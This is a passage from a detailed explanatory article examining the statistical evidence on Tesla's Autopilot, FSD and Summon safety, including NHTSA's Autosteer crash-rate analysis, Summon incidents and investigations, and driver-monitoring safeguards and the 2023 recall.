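Quality Control Systems Corp. asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017. The agency refused, saying that publication would harm Tesla competitively, and released the data in November 2018 only after Quality Control Systems sued.

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage at the time Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it. These gave the exact mileage at installation if they matched, but for most cars they differed or at least one was missing. NHTSA counted the miles it could not assign to before or after installation as zero, but it still counted the crashes.

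An invented example shows how missing mileage can distort the comparison. Suppose 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles before Autosteer and 10,000 miles after it, with two crashes in each period. The rate is two crashes per million miles both times. If the data lack the earlier mileage of 40 cars but still include both earlier crashes, the earlier rate becomes two crashes in 600,000 miles, or 3.3 per million. Autosteer then appears to have cut the crash rate by 40%, although the actual rate stayed the same.

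NHTSA's real data had the same problem:

| Odometer readings around installation | Cars | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 crashes in 42.0 million miles | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Both, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only the later one | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

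(The other 135 cars hardly affect the result.)

Eighteen of the 86 earlier crashes therefore had no corresponding mileage. Removing just those 18 lowers the earlier rate to 1.05 crashes per million miles and shrinks the improvement from 39% to 22%.

The 8,881 cars with a gap between their readings are a bigger problem. They drove about 58 million miles in those gaps, more than two and a half times the "before" mileage NHTSA counted for them. If they drove all those miles after receiving Autosteer, the overall crash rate fell by 51%. If they drove half before and half after, it fell by 21%, and if they drove them all before, it rose by 16%. Quality Control Systems Corp. found that most of the gap mileage belonged to cars with very little recorded mileage before Autosteer, which suggests that NHTSA undercounted the miles before Autosteer more than the miles after it.

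### The cars with complete records

Among the 5,714 cars with complete mileage data, the rate of airbag crashes rose 59% after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. In a statistical model that accounted for how far each car had driven, the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after installation (95% confidence interval 1.57 to 3.8).

This is poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes. With only 32 crashes before and 64 after, the true rise could be anywhere from about 4% to 140%, allowing only for chance. The model also produced the strange result that cars driven further were less likely to have had an airbag crash. Quality Control Systems Corp. conceded that this might mean the data were not accurate enough to use, but also suggested that crashed cars might have covered fewer miles because they were off the road for repairs.

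The way the cars were chosen also biases the data against Autosteer. The data include only cars that survived long enough to receive Autosteer, so they leave out crashes that destroyed a car before then but include crashes that destroyed one afterwards. Of the 86 cars that had an airbag crash before receiving Autosteer, 83 were later back on the road. That share is surprisingly high for crashes this severe, most likely because many of the worst early crashes are missing.

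NHTSA did not defend its figure at length. It told Autocar that it was reviewing the analysis "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. By May 2018, before it released the data, it had begun to call its own calculation "cursory". Tesla did not publicly object to the release, and by then it was publishing its own crash rates.

### Tesla's quarterly reports

Since 2018 Tesla has reported how many miles its cars travel per crash with and without Autopilot. It counts a crash if an airbag or another active restraint deployed, and assigns it to Autopilot if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. Tesla's figures for the first quarter of 2021 work out to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot, compared with 48.8 for cars driven manually with active safety features on, such as emergency braking.

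Drivers mostly use Autopilot on motorways, which have no junctions, cyclists or oncoming traffic, so the roads may partly explain why it seems to halve the risk of a crash. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimated how much of the difference came from the roads. In the MIT recordings, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. An earlier US study that filmed about 3,500 drivers in their own cars found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off the motorway as on it.

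For the first quarter of 2021, the adjustment works like this. Call Autopilot's motorway crash rate *m*, so that its rate on other roads is 2.01*m*. Then

0.93*m* + 0.07 × 2.01*m* = 23.9

which makes *m* 22.3 on motorways and the rate on other roads 44.9. The drivers in the US study did 28% of their miles on motorways. With that mixture of roads, Autopilot's rate would have been

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

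The same steps change the manual rate only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual miles were already close to the ordinary mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter falls from 51% to 22%. Across all 11 quarters that Goodall studied, the average advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was higher than the manual rate.

The 10% figure, often quoted as Autopilot's true benefit, depends heavily on the figure of 2.01. Goodall took that from crashes serious enough to report to the police, which were more than ten times as common per mile as the crashes Tesla counts. In the same US study, crashes that set off an airbag were about as frequent on motorways as elsewhere, though that comparison rests on roughly nine crashes. National figures instead suggest a ratio above 2.01. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, notes that interstates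 carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so other roads had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile.

Putting each of these ratios into Goodall's method gives very different answers:

| Crashes per mile off the motorway, relative to on it | Where the ratio comes from | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate, compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Airbag crashes, US driver study | 47% lower |
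| 1.8 | Severe crashes, same study | 15% lower |
| 2.0 | Severe and police-reportable crashes (Goodall's choice) | 10% lower |
| 3.2 | All crashes, interstates against other roads | 24% higher |

Autopilot neither raises nor lowers the crash rate if the ratio is about 2.3. Tesla could settle whether Autopilot lowered crash rates by publishing its crashes and miles for each type of road, but these reports gave neither breakdown.

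Goodall's adjustment also does not account for differences within a road type. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave the motorway, when crashes are more likely, and they may avoid using it in rain or snow, so those riskier miles count as manual driving.

### Comparisons with the average American driver

Tesla also compares its cars with the national average, a comparison affected by the age of drivers and cars. About 48% of the Tesla owners in the survey Goodall used were between 55 and 74, compared with 27% of American licence holders. Fewer than 1% were under 25, an age group that makes up 12% of licence holders and crashes about twice as often per mile as drivers in general. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment does not change the comparison between Autopilot and manual driving, because nobody outside Tesla knows whether older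 or younger owners use Autopilot more.

The cars differ too. Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old. Many cars in the national average therefore lack the emergency braking that any new Tesla has.

These differences affect the most recent Autopilot figures. According to InsideEVs, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025 and put the national average at one per 702,000 miles. The Autopilot figure had worsened for three quarters in a row. Collision Repair Mag gives Tesla's figure for driving without Autopilot as one crash per 993,000 miles.

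That last comparison, between Teslas and other Teslas, looks fairer, but Tesla revised it in an odd way. In January 2023 the company changed all its past figures and merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features, into one. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new figures. For the first quarter of 2021, the Autopilot rate fell slightly, to 21.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The new manual rate was 101.6, while the old rate with safety features on had been 48.8. The revision made Autopilot appear nearly five times as safe as manual driving in that quarter, instead of twice as safe.

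The new manual rate is almost the same as the old rate for cars with their safety features off, which implies that most manual miles were driven with those features off. This is hard to believe, because a Tesla turns on its emergency braking at the start of every drive, and when researchers checked cars of various makes brought in for servicing, 93% of the crash-prevention systems were on. Tesla said that it had removed duplicate records and crashes in which no restraint deployed, but that would not explain such a large change. Tesla may count a car as lacking active safety when only some of the features are off. Goodall could not determine the reason from the published data.

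### Separating the brakes from the steering

Insurers know which cars have which features and how often their owners make claims, information that Tesla's critics lack. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister body of IIHS, studied the Model S in 2018. According to Quality Control Systems Corp., HLDI found 13% fewer claims for damage to the owner's own car once Autopilot was enabled, but no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. A system that prevented serious crashes should eventually reduce injury claims too, but these are rarer, so a modest fall would be easy to miss.

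Other makes allow a cleaner test because some cars had emergency braking alone while others of the same model also had lane centring. In 2021 HLDI found that Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without it. Adding adaptive cruise control or Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, brought no further reduction. BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, but adding lane centring brought no further reduction. The larger reduction in BMWs with adaptive cruise control may have been due to better emergency braking, because Cicchino later discovered that BMW fitted a better emergency braking system to those cars.

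Claims data cover every kind of road, so a benefit confined to motorways might not show up in them. Cicchino used police reports from 17 states and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on motorways, the crashes a Level 2 system is most likely to prevent. BMWs with lane centring had no fewer of these crashes than BMWs that only corrected the steering when the car drifted out of its lane. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had fewer, but they also had fewer crashes on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have had the system on. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible, such as better headlights, though Cicchino could not tell which cars had them.

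If NHTSA had made the same check in 2017, comparing crashes on motorways and city streets before and after Autosteer, it might have noticed that something was wrong with its result.

In the IIHS (2024) summary of this research, its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That goes somewhat further than the data support. Cicchino knew which cars had the systems but not how often drivers used them, so a small benefit among regular users could disappear in an average over all owners. Also, neither of the cars studied was a Tesla.

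The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger and still improving. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an HLDI study of Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Front emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13%. The fullest package, which added features such as pedestrian detection and automatic braking in reverse, reduced them by 39%. None of the packages included lane centring. Teslas have emergency braking whether or not Autopilot is on, so researchers who compare crash rates without holding it constant can easily attribute its benefits to Autosteer.

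### The newest figures, for Full Self-Driving

Tesla's recent statistics mostly concern FSD (Supervised), a far more capable system than the Autopilot of 2015, and some of them repeat earlier mistakes. Tesla estimates the national average for serious crashes from federal data on crashes in which at least one car had to be towed, then compares it with crashes in its own fleet that set off an airbag or similar restraint. Many cars need towing after crashes that trigger no airbag, so the comparison makes the average driver look worse than they should. A letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) points out that Tesla could have used federal figures on airbag crashes instead. According to Electrek's *Tesla's own AI trainers don't trust 'Full Self-Driving' or its safety stats*, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla's method exaggerated FSD's advantage about threefold.

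The evidence Tesla assembled for European regulators in 2026 is better. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have their active safety features on, and does so separately for each class of road. This addresses the two largest faults in the Autopilot reports. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, differences big enough that they may well reflect a real benefit.

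The differences Tesla reports may also be too large. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre, and that the results are not estimates of cause and effect. It reports that minor collisions during motorway lane changes were 99% less frequent with FSD. A difference that extreme suggests that drivers make some lane changes themselves in situations FSD seldom faces, such as a last-second swerve. Tesla's five-second rule could also exaggerate the difference, because if FSD steers into a dangerous situation and the driver takes control six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window.

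Outsiders cannot check any of this because NHTSA collects crash reports from manufacturers but not mileage. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the company, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, well over twice as many as a year earlier. It argues that crashes have grown faster than miles driven. But the share of FSD miles driven off the motorway also rose from 36% to 42%, according to Tesla's reports, and a change in the mix of roads can raise the crash rate even if the system gets no worse on any type of road.

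The statistics for early Autopilot show no clear benefit or harm, but they are too weak to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Tesla therefore had no sound basis for presenting it as a proven safety feature, and critics can't treat the 59% rise as proof that it was dangerous. Tesla could make a much better estimate from its odometer readings and crash records by comparing cars of the same model and year, with and without Autopilot, on the same kinds of road.

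## How Summon performed in car parks and driveways

Tesla's published crash rates are almost no use for judging Summon because they leave out any crash too gentle to set off an airbag or similar restraint. Outsiders have had to rely on owners' accounts, tests by the American magazine Consumer Reports and one NHTSA investigation. These sources record many bumps and no injuries. They cover three quite different versions of the feature, each letting the person in charge stand farther from the car than the one before.

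| | Summon (2016) | Smart Summon (2019) | Actually Smart Summon (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Moves straight into or out of a space | Drives across a car park to its owner | The same, over a longer range |
| Where the user stands | Within 10 feet | Within 200 feet, in sight of the car | Farther away than before |
| What the user can watch | The car | The car | The car, and live video from its cameras |
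| How the user stops it | At first, by pressing a button or a door handle | By letting go of a button in the app | By letting go of a button in the app |

### Consumer Reports and the dead-man's switch

Consumer Reports tried the first version of Summon on its own Model S within weeks of release. At a test site in Connecticut, staff put out things a family might leave in a driveway, including a duffel bag and a bicycle, and the car hit them. One tester damaged a wheel against a kerb in his garage because he could not stop the car in time.

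Tesla had warned owners that the car could miss low or narrow objects, so the collisions were not very surprising. The magazine was more concerned about how hard the car might be to stop. One press set it moving, and it continued until the user pressed again or the car detected an obstacle. Someone who dropped the key or fumbled with its unmarked buttons might take an extra second or two to stop the car. The car also kept going when the testers closed the phone app.

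Consumer Reports wanted Summon to have a dead-man's switch, a control that works only while someone holds it down. Lawnmowers have them, and BMW's remote parking system in Europe already required the driver to keep holding the key. The magazine thought the danger was fairly low at such slow speeds, but saw no reason to accept it when the fix was so simple.

Within days, Tesla agreed to change how drivers controlled Summon. It told Consumer Reports that owners would now have to start Summon from the app and keep a finger on the screen, a change the magazine applauded. *Tesla Adds Another Layer of Safety to Its Driverless Parking Tech* (Korosec, 2016) dates the change to 10 February 2016, the day after Korosec reported that Tesla had called Summon its most significant step towards safe autonomous cars.

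The software that owners received was less strict. According to the release notes in Electrek's *Tesla pushes a new update with improved ‘Autopark’ and ‘Summon’ feature*, the hold-to-move mode was on by default, but owners could turn it off in the "Require Continuous Press" setting. If they did, they could start the car with one tap in the app or with the key, as before. A new option also allowed them to double-press the Park button, get out and let the car start by itself.

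An owner who chose that option had less control than with the original version, which had already worried Consumer Reports. The original required someone standing outside to press a button to make the car move, but now the owner could take the last deliberate action from the driver's seat, several seconds before the car moved.

### The Model S under a trailer in Utah

On 29 April 2016 Jared Overton parked a Model S behind a trailer on a street in Lindon, Utah, and went on an errand. He came back to find the car partly under the trailer with its windscreen smashed. Overton said the car had started by itself, but Tesla replied that he had activated Summon.

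The Verge's *Driver whose Tesla Model S crashed while using Summon* quotes Tesla's letter describing what the car had logged. The driver pressed the gear selector button twice, which put the car in Park and requested Summon. The car chimed and showed a touchscreen message with a cancel button, which the driver did not press. The driver released the brake within the next second and got out two seconds later. The door closed three seconds after that, and Summon began to move the car after another three seconds. Someone opened the driver's door again about five minutes and 16 seconds later.

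Overton insisted that he had not activated anything. *Tesla Responds to Self-Driving Model S Accident Claims* (Courtney, 2016) reports him saying that he had been within earshot for at least 15 to 20 seconds and would have heard the impact. He had been showing the car to a worker from a nearby business, who backed up his story. Other reports differ on how long he stayed. *Tesla Drivers Claim Autopilot Caused Crashes* (Morris, 2016) gives about 30 seconds, and The Verge gives 20 seconds to a minute.

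Whether Overton stayed for 20 seconds or a full minute matters because Tesla said the Model S moved at no more than 1.06 mph in Summon. At that speed, it would need about 25 seconds to cover 39 feet, the farthest Summon would move it. According to Tesla's log, the car set off six seconds after Overton got out. If he stayed for 20 seconds, it had moved at most 22 feet by the time he left, and might not have reached the trailer if he had parked well back. If he stayed for a full minute, it would almost certainly have hit the trailer while he was there.

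Courtney thought the car could have crept away without anyone noticing. Brad Templeton is more doubtful in *Did a Tesla self-crash in self-park mode?*, a post on his blog Brad Ideas, because a car using Summon also flashes its hazard lights. He would generally believe a log over a memory, but he found the two accounts "surprisingly at odds".

Overton most likely pressed the Park button twice accidentally and walked away sooner than he remembered. Pressing it twice is an easy mistake, and people are bad at judging short intervals afterwards. But the double press could have started Summon only if someone had already turned the feature on and switched off the hold-to-move mode. The February update had turned Summon off for everyone who was using it, so someone must have gone through the settings within the previous eleven weeks or so.

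This explanation depends on records only Tesla held, in a dispute about whether Tesla was at fault. The passage The Verge quotes also doesn't give the time of the impact, which would have been the best test of Overton's story. Morris reports that in the same week Tesla used its data to answer another owner, Arianna Simpson, who blamed Autopilot for not braking. The data showed she had tapped the brake pedal, which switched Autopilot off. Neither owner could check Tesla's account against an independent record.

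Even if the log is right, it does not explain why the car hit a trailer directly ahead of it. The bed of the trailer stuck out above the car's low-mounted ultrasonic sensors. Tesla had warned that the car might miss things "hanging from the ceiling", but an owner might not realize that this applied to a trailer in the street. The warning also confined Summon to private property, so it should not have been used there. Templeton suggested that even a crude map would have let the car flag an attempt to use Summon at the side of a road.

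Tesla's regional service manager blamed Overton for not being "properly attentive to the vehicle's surroundings", according to Electrek's *Tesla Model S driver claims his car crashed into a trailer*. That description fits poorly with Overton's own account, in which he did not know that Summon was on. People can fail to supervise a machine because they do not know they are supposed to, as well as through inattention.

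Within about a week of the first news reports, Tesla changed the double-press start so that drivers had to choose a direction on the touchscreen before the car would move, Electrek reported. A Tesla spokesperson would not confirm that the change was linked to the crash. Whatever the reason, it was a good change, because if a driver ignored the message, the car would now presumably stay parked instead of moving.

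### Smart Summon meets other people's cars

The 2016 version of Summon mostly put the owner's property at risk, but Smart Summon drove cars through car parks among other drivers and pedestrians. Tesla released it in late September 2019 to customers who had paid $6,000 for the Full Self-Driving package. On its website, Tesla promised, "Your parked car will come find you anywhere in a parking lot. Really."

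According to TechTalks' *Tesla Smart Summon*, the car had to be within 200 feet of its owner, moved at up to 6 mph and stopped if the owner let go of the button. Tesla also required a clear line of sight and told owners to be especially careful around fast-moving people, bicycles and cars.

Owners soon posted videos. Insurance Journal (2019) describes one of a Tesla hitting a garage wall and another of a reversing vehicle hitting a Tesla. Roddie Hasan, from Dallas, filmed a near miss with an SUV on the first attempt at using Summon. Hasan expected the Tesla to "see" the SUV and stop, but let go of the button when the Tesla did not slow down.

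Hasan's intervention worked, but it also shows why it is hard to decide when to let go. An owner who lets go whenever another car approaches will wait a long time for the Tesla, but giving it a chance to react leaves it less room to stop. At 6 mph a car covers about four metres in the 1.5 seconds a person might take to notice a problem and respond, compared with 70 centimetres at the 1.06 mph of the first Summon. From 200 feet away, it is hard to judge whether a gap between two cars is four metres or six.

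Many owners had no trouble. One filmed a car that crept around a car park for more than a minute and arrived safely. Autoblog (2019) found few accidents among the videos and was more struck by how clumsy the cars were and how many people ignored the line-of-sight rule. KTLA (2019) reproduced a clip from a critic of Tesla that was said to show a car crossing a busy car park for over two minutes out of its owner's sight. NPR (2019) reported that Tesla's own promotional video showed a car apparently going the wrong way through a car park.

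Musk tweeted that owners had used Smart Summon more than 550,000 times in the first few days. Ten crashes would be a rate of about one in 55,000 uses, and a hundred would be about one in 5,500. The videos don't show which rate is closer to the real one, because owners chose what to post.

Consumer Reports tested Smart Summon on a Model 3 for several days, at its track and in nearby car parks. Governing's *Smart Summon Needs Work Before It Lives Up to Its Billing* reports that the car sometimes stopped for no apparent reason and did not always keep to its lane. In one private car park, it worked in one section but shut down in another because it had misidentified the area as a public road. According to Business Insider, it also went the wrong way down a one-way lane, though it drove cautiously and worked as intended in some circumstances. In Naughton's *Tesla Smart Summon Feature Called ‘Glitchy’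 by Consumer Reports* (2019), Jake Fisher, who ran the magazine's car tests, said customers were really paying to take part in "a kind of science experiment".

Summon's shutdown after mistaking a car park for a public road shows that Tesla was by then trying to enforce its ban on street use in software. In 2016 the ban had been only a written warning. The software was imperfect, but an unnecessary shutdown in a car park is a nuisance and far less serious than the harm a car could do by driving onto a public road.

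Wrong-way driving was harder to fix. According to The Hindu, Consumer Reports found in a later assessment of Full Self-Driving that Smart Summon still sometimes drove on the wrong side of car-park lanes.

NHTSA said it was gathering information about Summon but did not announce a formal investigation. The California DMV considered the feature legal because the person with the phone was a "human operator" in control of the car.

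### NHTSA's investigation, 2025 to 2026

Tesla replaced Smart Summon with Actually Smart Summon in September 2024. NHTSA opened investigation PE24033 on 6 January 2025. The agency had one complaint about a crash with the new version and at least three media reports of similar crashes, in which cars had failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. NHTSA's *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025) also cites 12 earlier complaints about similar crashes with Smart Summon. In several of the alleged crashes, the user had too little time to react, even by releasing the button.

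NHTSA noted that Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under the agency's standing order on automated driving. *Tesla feature that allows drivers to summon parked cars using their phones* (Hetzner, 2025) treats this as an alleged breach of the rules. NHTSA did not allege a breach, and the order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads, so Tesla may not have had to report a bump in a private car park.

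By the time NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, it knew of many more incidents. Its *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) covers an estimated 2,585,000 cars and lists 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes. The records of 82 crashes came from Tesla's own files. None of the incidents involved an injury, and the agency had no reports of a car hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, setting off an airbag or needing a tow.

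NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said that closing it "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist" and that it could act again. Electrek noted that there was no recall. The severity of the incidents seems to have mattered a lot. The month before, NHTSA had moved an inquiry into Full Self-Driving to the stage that usually precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

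The agency put the incident rate at a fraction of 1% of "millions" of sessions. That wording makes Summon sound riskier than it was, since 1% of two million sessions would be 20,000 incidents. The 97 crashes work out at one in about 20,600 sessions if there were two million, or one in about 103,000 if there were ten million. But sessions are very short. If the average one covered 50 metres, those rates would mean a crash every 640 or 3,200 miles. Drivers scrape their cars while parking too, and nobody has measured how often they do so over the same manoeuvres, so neither figure shows whether Summon is better or worse than a person.

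The true number of crashes is probably higher. Impacts this gentle seldom trigger an automatic report, so someone had to tell Tesla or NHTSA about most of these, and an owner who has nudged a bollard may not report it. Outsiders cannot calculate a reliable crash rate because Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to keep the number, length and distance of sessions secret "in perpetuity". Tesla later requested the same secrecy for details of the feature's built-in restrictions and safeguards.

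### How the crashes happened

In almost all the incidents, the car or the person using the app failed to detect something close by or to respond to it properly, typically early in a session. The app did not show users the whole area around the car, so they could not always tell that it was about to hit something, for example as it reversed close to an obstacle or a kerb. The cars mostly hit parking gates, vehicles in the next space and short bollards.

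The start of a session is the hardest part to supervise. A parked car may have half a metre of clearance, and its owner may be on the far side of the car park. At 3 mph, the car crosses half a metre in less than 0.4 seconds. Even a user who is staring at the phone and has a perfect view cannot see a wrong move, lift a finger and stop the car in that time, and any delay in the app makes the response slower.

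In two other crashes, snow partly or completely covered the forward cameras. Each car failed to detect the blockage and drove through the car park until it hit an unoccupied parked vehicle. Both users could see on their phones that the camera was obstructed but did not stop the car. In another incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the user did not intervene.

NHTSA does not explain why these people kept going. They may have been watching the car instead of the phone, or looking at the phone without understanding what a white picture meant. They may also have assumed that a car that could not see would not drive. That would have been a reasonable assumption, and it was closer to the truth after the updates.

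Tesla released six updates during the investigation, the first two on 15 January 2025, nine days after it began. Four concerned blocked cameras, including cases in which the car failed to detect a blockage caused by snow or condensation. The other two, in February and November 2025, improved how the car detected gates and other objects. According to NHTSA's summary, the updates improved the car's ability to detect problems but didn't give the user a fuller view.

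### The phone user as a safety backstop

A person supervising Summon has some advantages over a driver using Autopilot on the motorway. The job usually lasts a minute or two, so there is less time to get bored. Stopping is usually the right response in a car park, but it can cause a crash on a motorway. Doing nothing can also be safe with Summon, because the car stops if the user drops the phone. On Autopilot, the car keeps moving if the driver does nothing, at least until the warnings run out.

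Summon's greatest safety advantage is its low speed. Eight days after Overton's car went under a trailer at about 1 mph, the Williston driver's car went under another at 74 mph, with roughly 5,000 times as much energy for the same weight. Summon's good injury record is therefore due in large part to low speed and is weaker evidence of how well people supervise it. Slow cars can still hurt people, and Consumer Reports urged owners to be vigilant because of the risk to children and pets.

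In other ways, the person with the phone is worse off than a driver, who has mirrors and feels the car turn or accelerate. A Summon user can only stop the car, and has to divide their attention between a distant vehicle and a small screen. In *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla about delays in the app and whether the fisheye camera view affected users' awareness of their surroundings. It also asked for any safety studies of people controlling partly automated cars from outside. The closing document does not mention such a study, though Tesla may have sent one.

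Summon's dead-man's switch shows only that a finger is on the screen, much as force on the steering wheel shows only that a hand is there. It would have prevented the Utah crash if the owner had left it on, because nobody was holding a button. It didn't help in the snow, where the users apparently kept holding the button while the car drove towards a parked vehicle.

Consumer Reports argued in 2016 that if a car cannot be trusted to avoid every obstacle, its user needs a foolproof way to stop it. The later crashes suggest that this is necessary but not enough. The user also needs a view of the danger and time to respond, and may have neither at the start of a session. If a car is half a metre from a bollard, a user who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop the car in time only if it is moving at less than 0.75 mph, which is slower than even the first Summon. Tesla could keep the car below that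 speed for the first metre, which would add only a few seconds to the trip.

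## Which safeguards keep drivers attentive

Cars on sale today can't measure a driver's attention directly, so they track signs of it, such as force on the steering wheel or where the driver is looking, and warn the driver when those signs disappear. Tesla's warnings have become much stricter since 2016. Drivers have adapted to them, partly by learning how much inattention the car allows.

### What the sensors can detect

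Tesla's original method of detecting a driver's hands measures torque, or turning force, on the steering wheel. It registers a hand only if it moves the wheel slightly, so a driver resting a hand on the rim can produce the same reading as one with folded arms. Capacitive sensors, which some other carmakers use, detect a touch even when the wheel stays still.

The torque sensor sometimes misjudges whether a driver's hands are on the wheel. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla fitted with cameras for a month. Where the video showed the driver's hands, 52% of ordinary reminders to hold the wheel began while at least one hand was already on it. Drivers also ended 126 reminders by moving the wheel with a part of the body other than their hands. Other Tesla drivers have deliberately defeated the sensor.

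A camera pointed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor in the steering wheel does. It can detect a driver who has a hand on the wheel but is looking at a phone, which the torque sensor apparently could not do in the Mountain View crash. But it tracks only the eyes and head, so it will not detect a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. It also needs a clear view. Trained staff who reviewed the month of video could not tell where the driver was looking in 1,229 of 3,786 ordinary reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

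AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, compared the two methods in four cars. According to AAA's *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022), a Cadillac and a Subaru monitored the driver with infrared cameras, while a Hyundai and a Tesla Model 3 relied on the steering wheel. Test drivers let go of the wheel and looked down, or turned towards the centre console, or tried to beat the system. AAA's *Face It* concluded that only the cameras worked, and that even they were not foolproof. The test included only two cars of each type, and they differed in more than their sensors. For example, designers choose how long a car waits before it warns the driver, whichever sensor it uses.

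### How Tesla tightened its warnings

In early 2016, drivers using version 7.1 could go minutes at motorway speed before the car warned them to hold the wheel. Tesla had newly capped Autosteer's speed on residential and undivided roads, but drivers could still use it there. That September, version 8 added a lockout that gave drivers a reason to take the warnings seriously for the first time, because those who ignored them lost Autosteer for the rest of the drive.

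Tesla later made the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel depend on the car's speed. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) reports that Tesla's specification allowed 60 seconds at 25 mph but only 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 70 mph the limit works out to about 25 seconds, in which the car travels about half a mile.

In 2021 Tesla began using the camera above the mirror to check on drivers. The change did not reach every car at once. The Model 3s in the month-long study had the camera and ran 2021 and 2022 software, but still monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque. Consumer Reports called the new monitoring inadequate, according to an InsideEVs headline.

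The largest change came with the recall of December 2023, which covered 2,031,220 cars and consisted of a software download. NHTSA had presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began in October. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA, the company wrote that it was acting "in the interest of resolving" the investigation, and it listed only nine warranty claims that might be related. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out the five parts of the remedy:

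| Problem | What Tesla changed |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not notice that the car has stopped steering | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With it on, an accidental nudge of the wheel also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the motorway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls, such as lights, on other roads |
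| Drivers stop watching as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers stop watching later in the drive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Drivers miss the alerts | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The closer monitoring at the start fits MIT's camera recordings, which showed owners looking away almost as soon as the car was steering. The change for other roads is too weak for the problem it addresses. Tesla said in the same recall report that it had designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, but drivers could still switch it on elsewhere.

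### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation on 25 April 2024 and the same day opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had the new software. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path. In six, the car lost grip, and in five, the driver had apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident.

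These crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every failure, but they are weak evidence about whether it helped. NHTSA's earlier files contained 216 crashes of the same three kinds from about a year ending in August 2023, or roughly 17 a month. NHTSA counted 20 between the start of the recall and the opening of the query, or fewer than five a month. This apparent large improvement is uncertain because many cars did not have the update for the whole period, reports can arrive late, and NHTSA called its count preliminary.

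When NHTSA engineers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The recall may therefore have done little for drivers whose camera is blocked, or whose car has none. Since releasing the new software, Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the monitoring after start-up. On recalled cars, the single-pull setting was off unless the owner turned it on in a menu, and drivers could turn it off again even while the car was moving.

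To measure the remedy's effect properly, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly Autopilot mileage with and without it, and for counts of warnings and suspensions. Those figures would let the agency compare crashes per mile before and after the remedy. In August, the agency gave Tesla more time to answer part of the request (NHTSA, 2024), and it does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 recalled cars, or 98.8%, as having received the software by the end of 2025. Some drivers evidently still find ways to stop supervising. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a letter from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos, 17 of them from 2026, cover both Autopilot and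 FSD. They cannot show how common this is, and some may be staged. Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards with the camera obstructed. The agency had done so in 2024, at least in a preliminary way, but it has made little from the query public.

### A month of reminders

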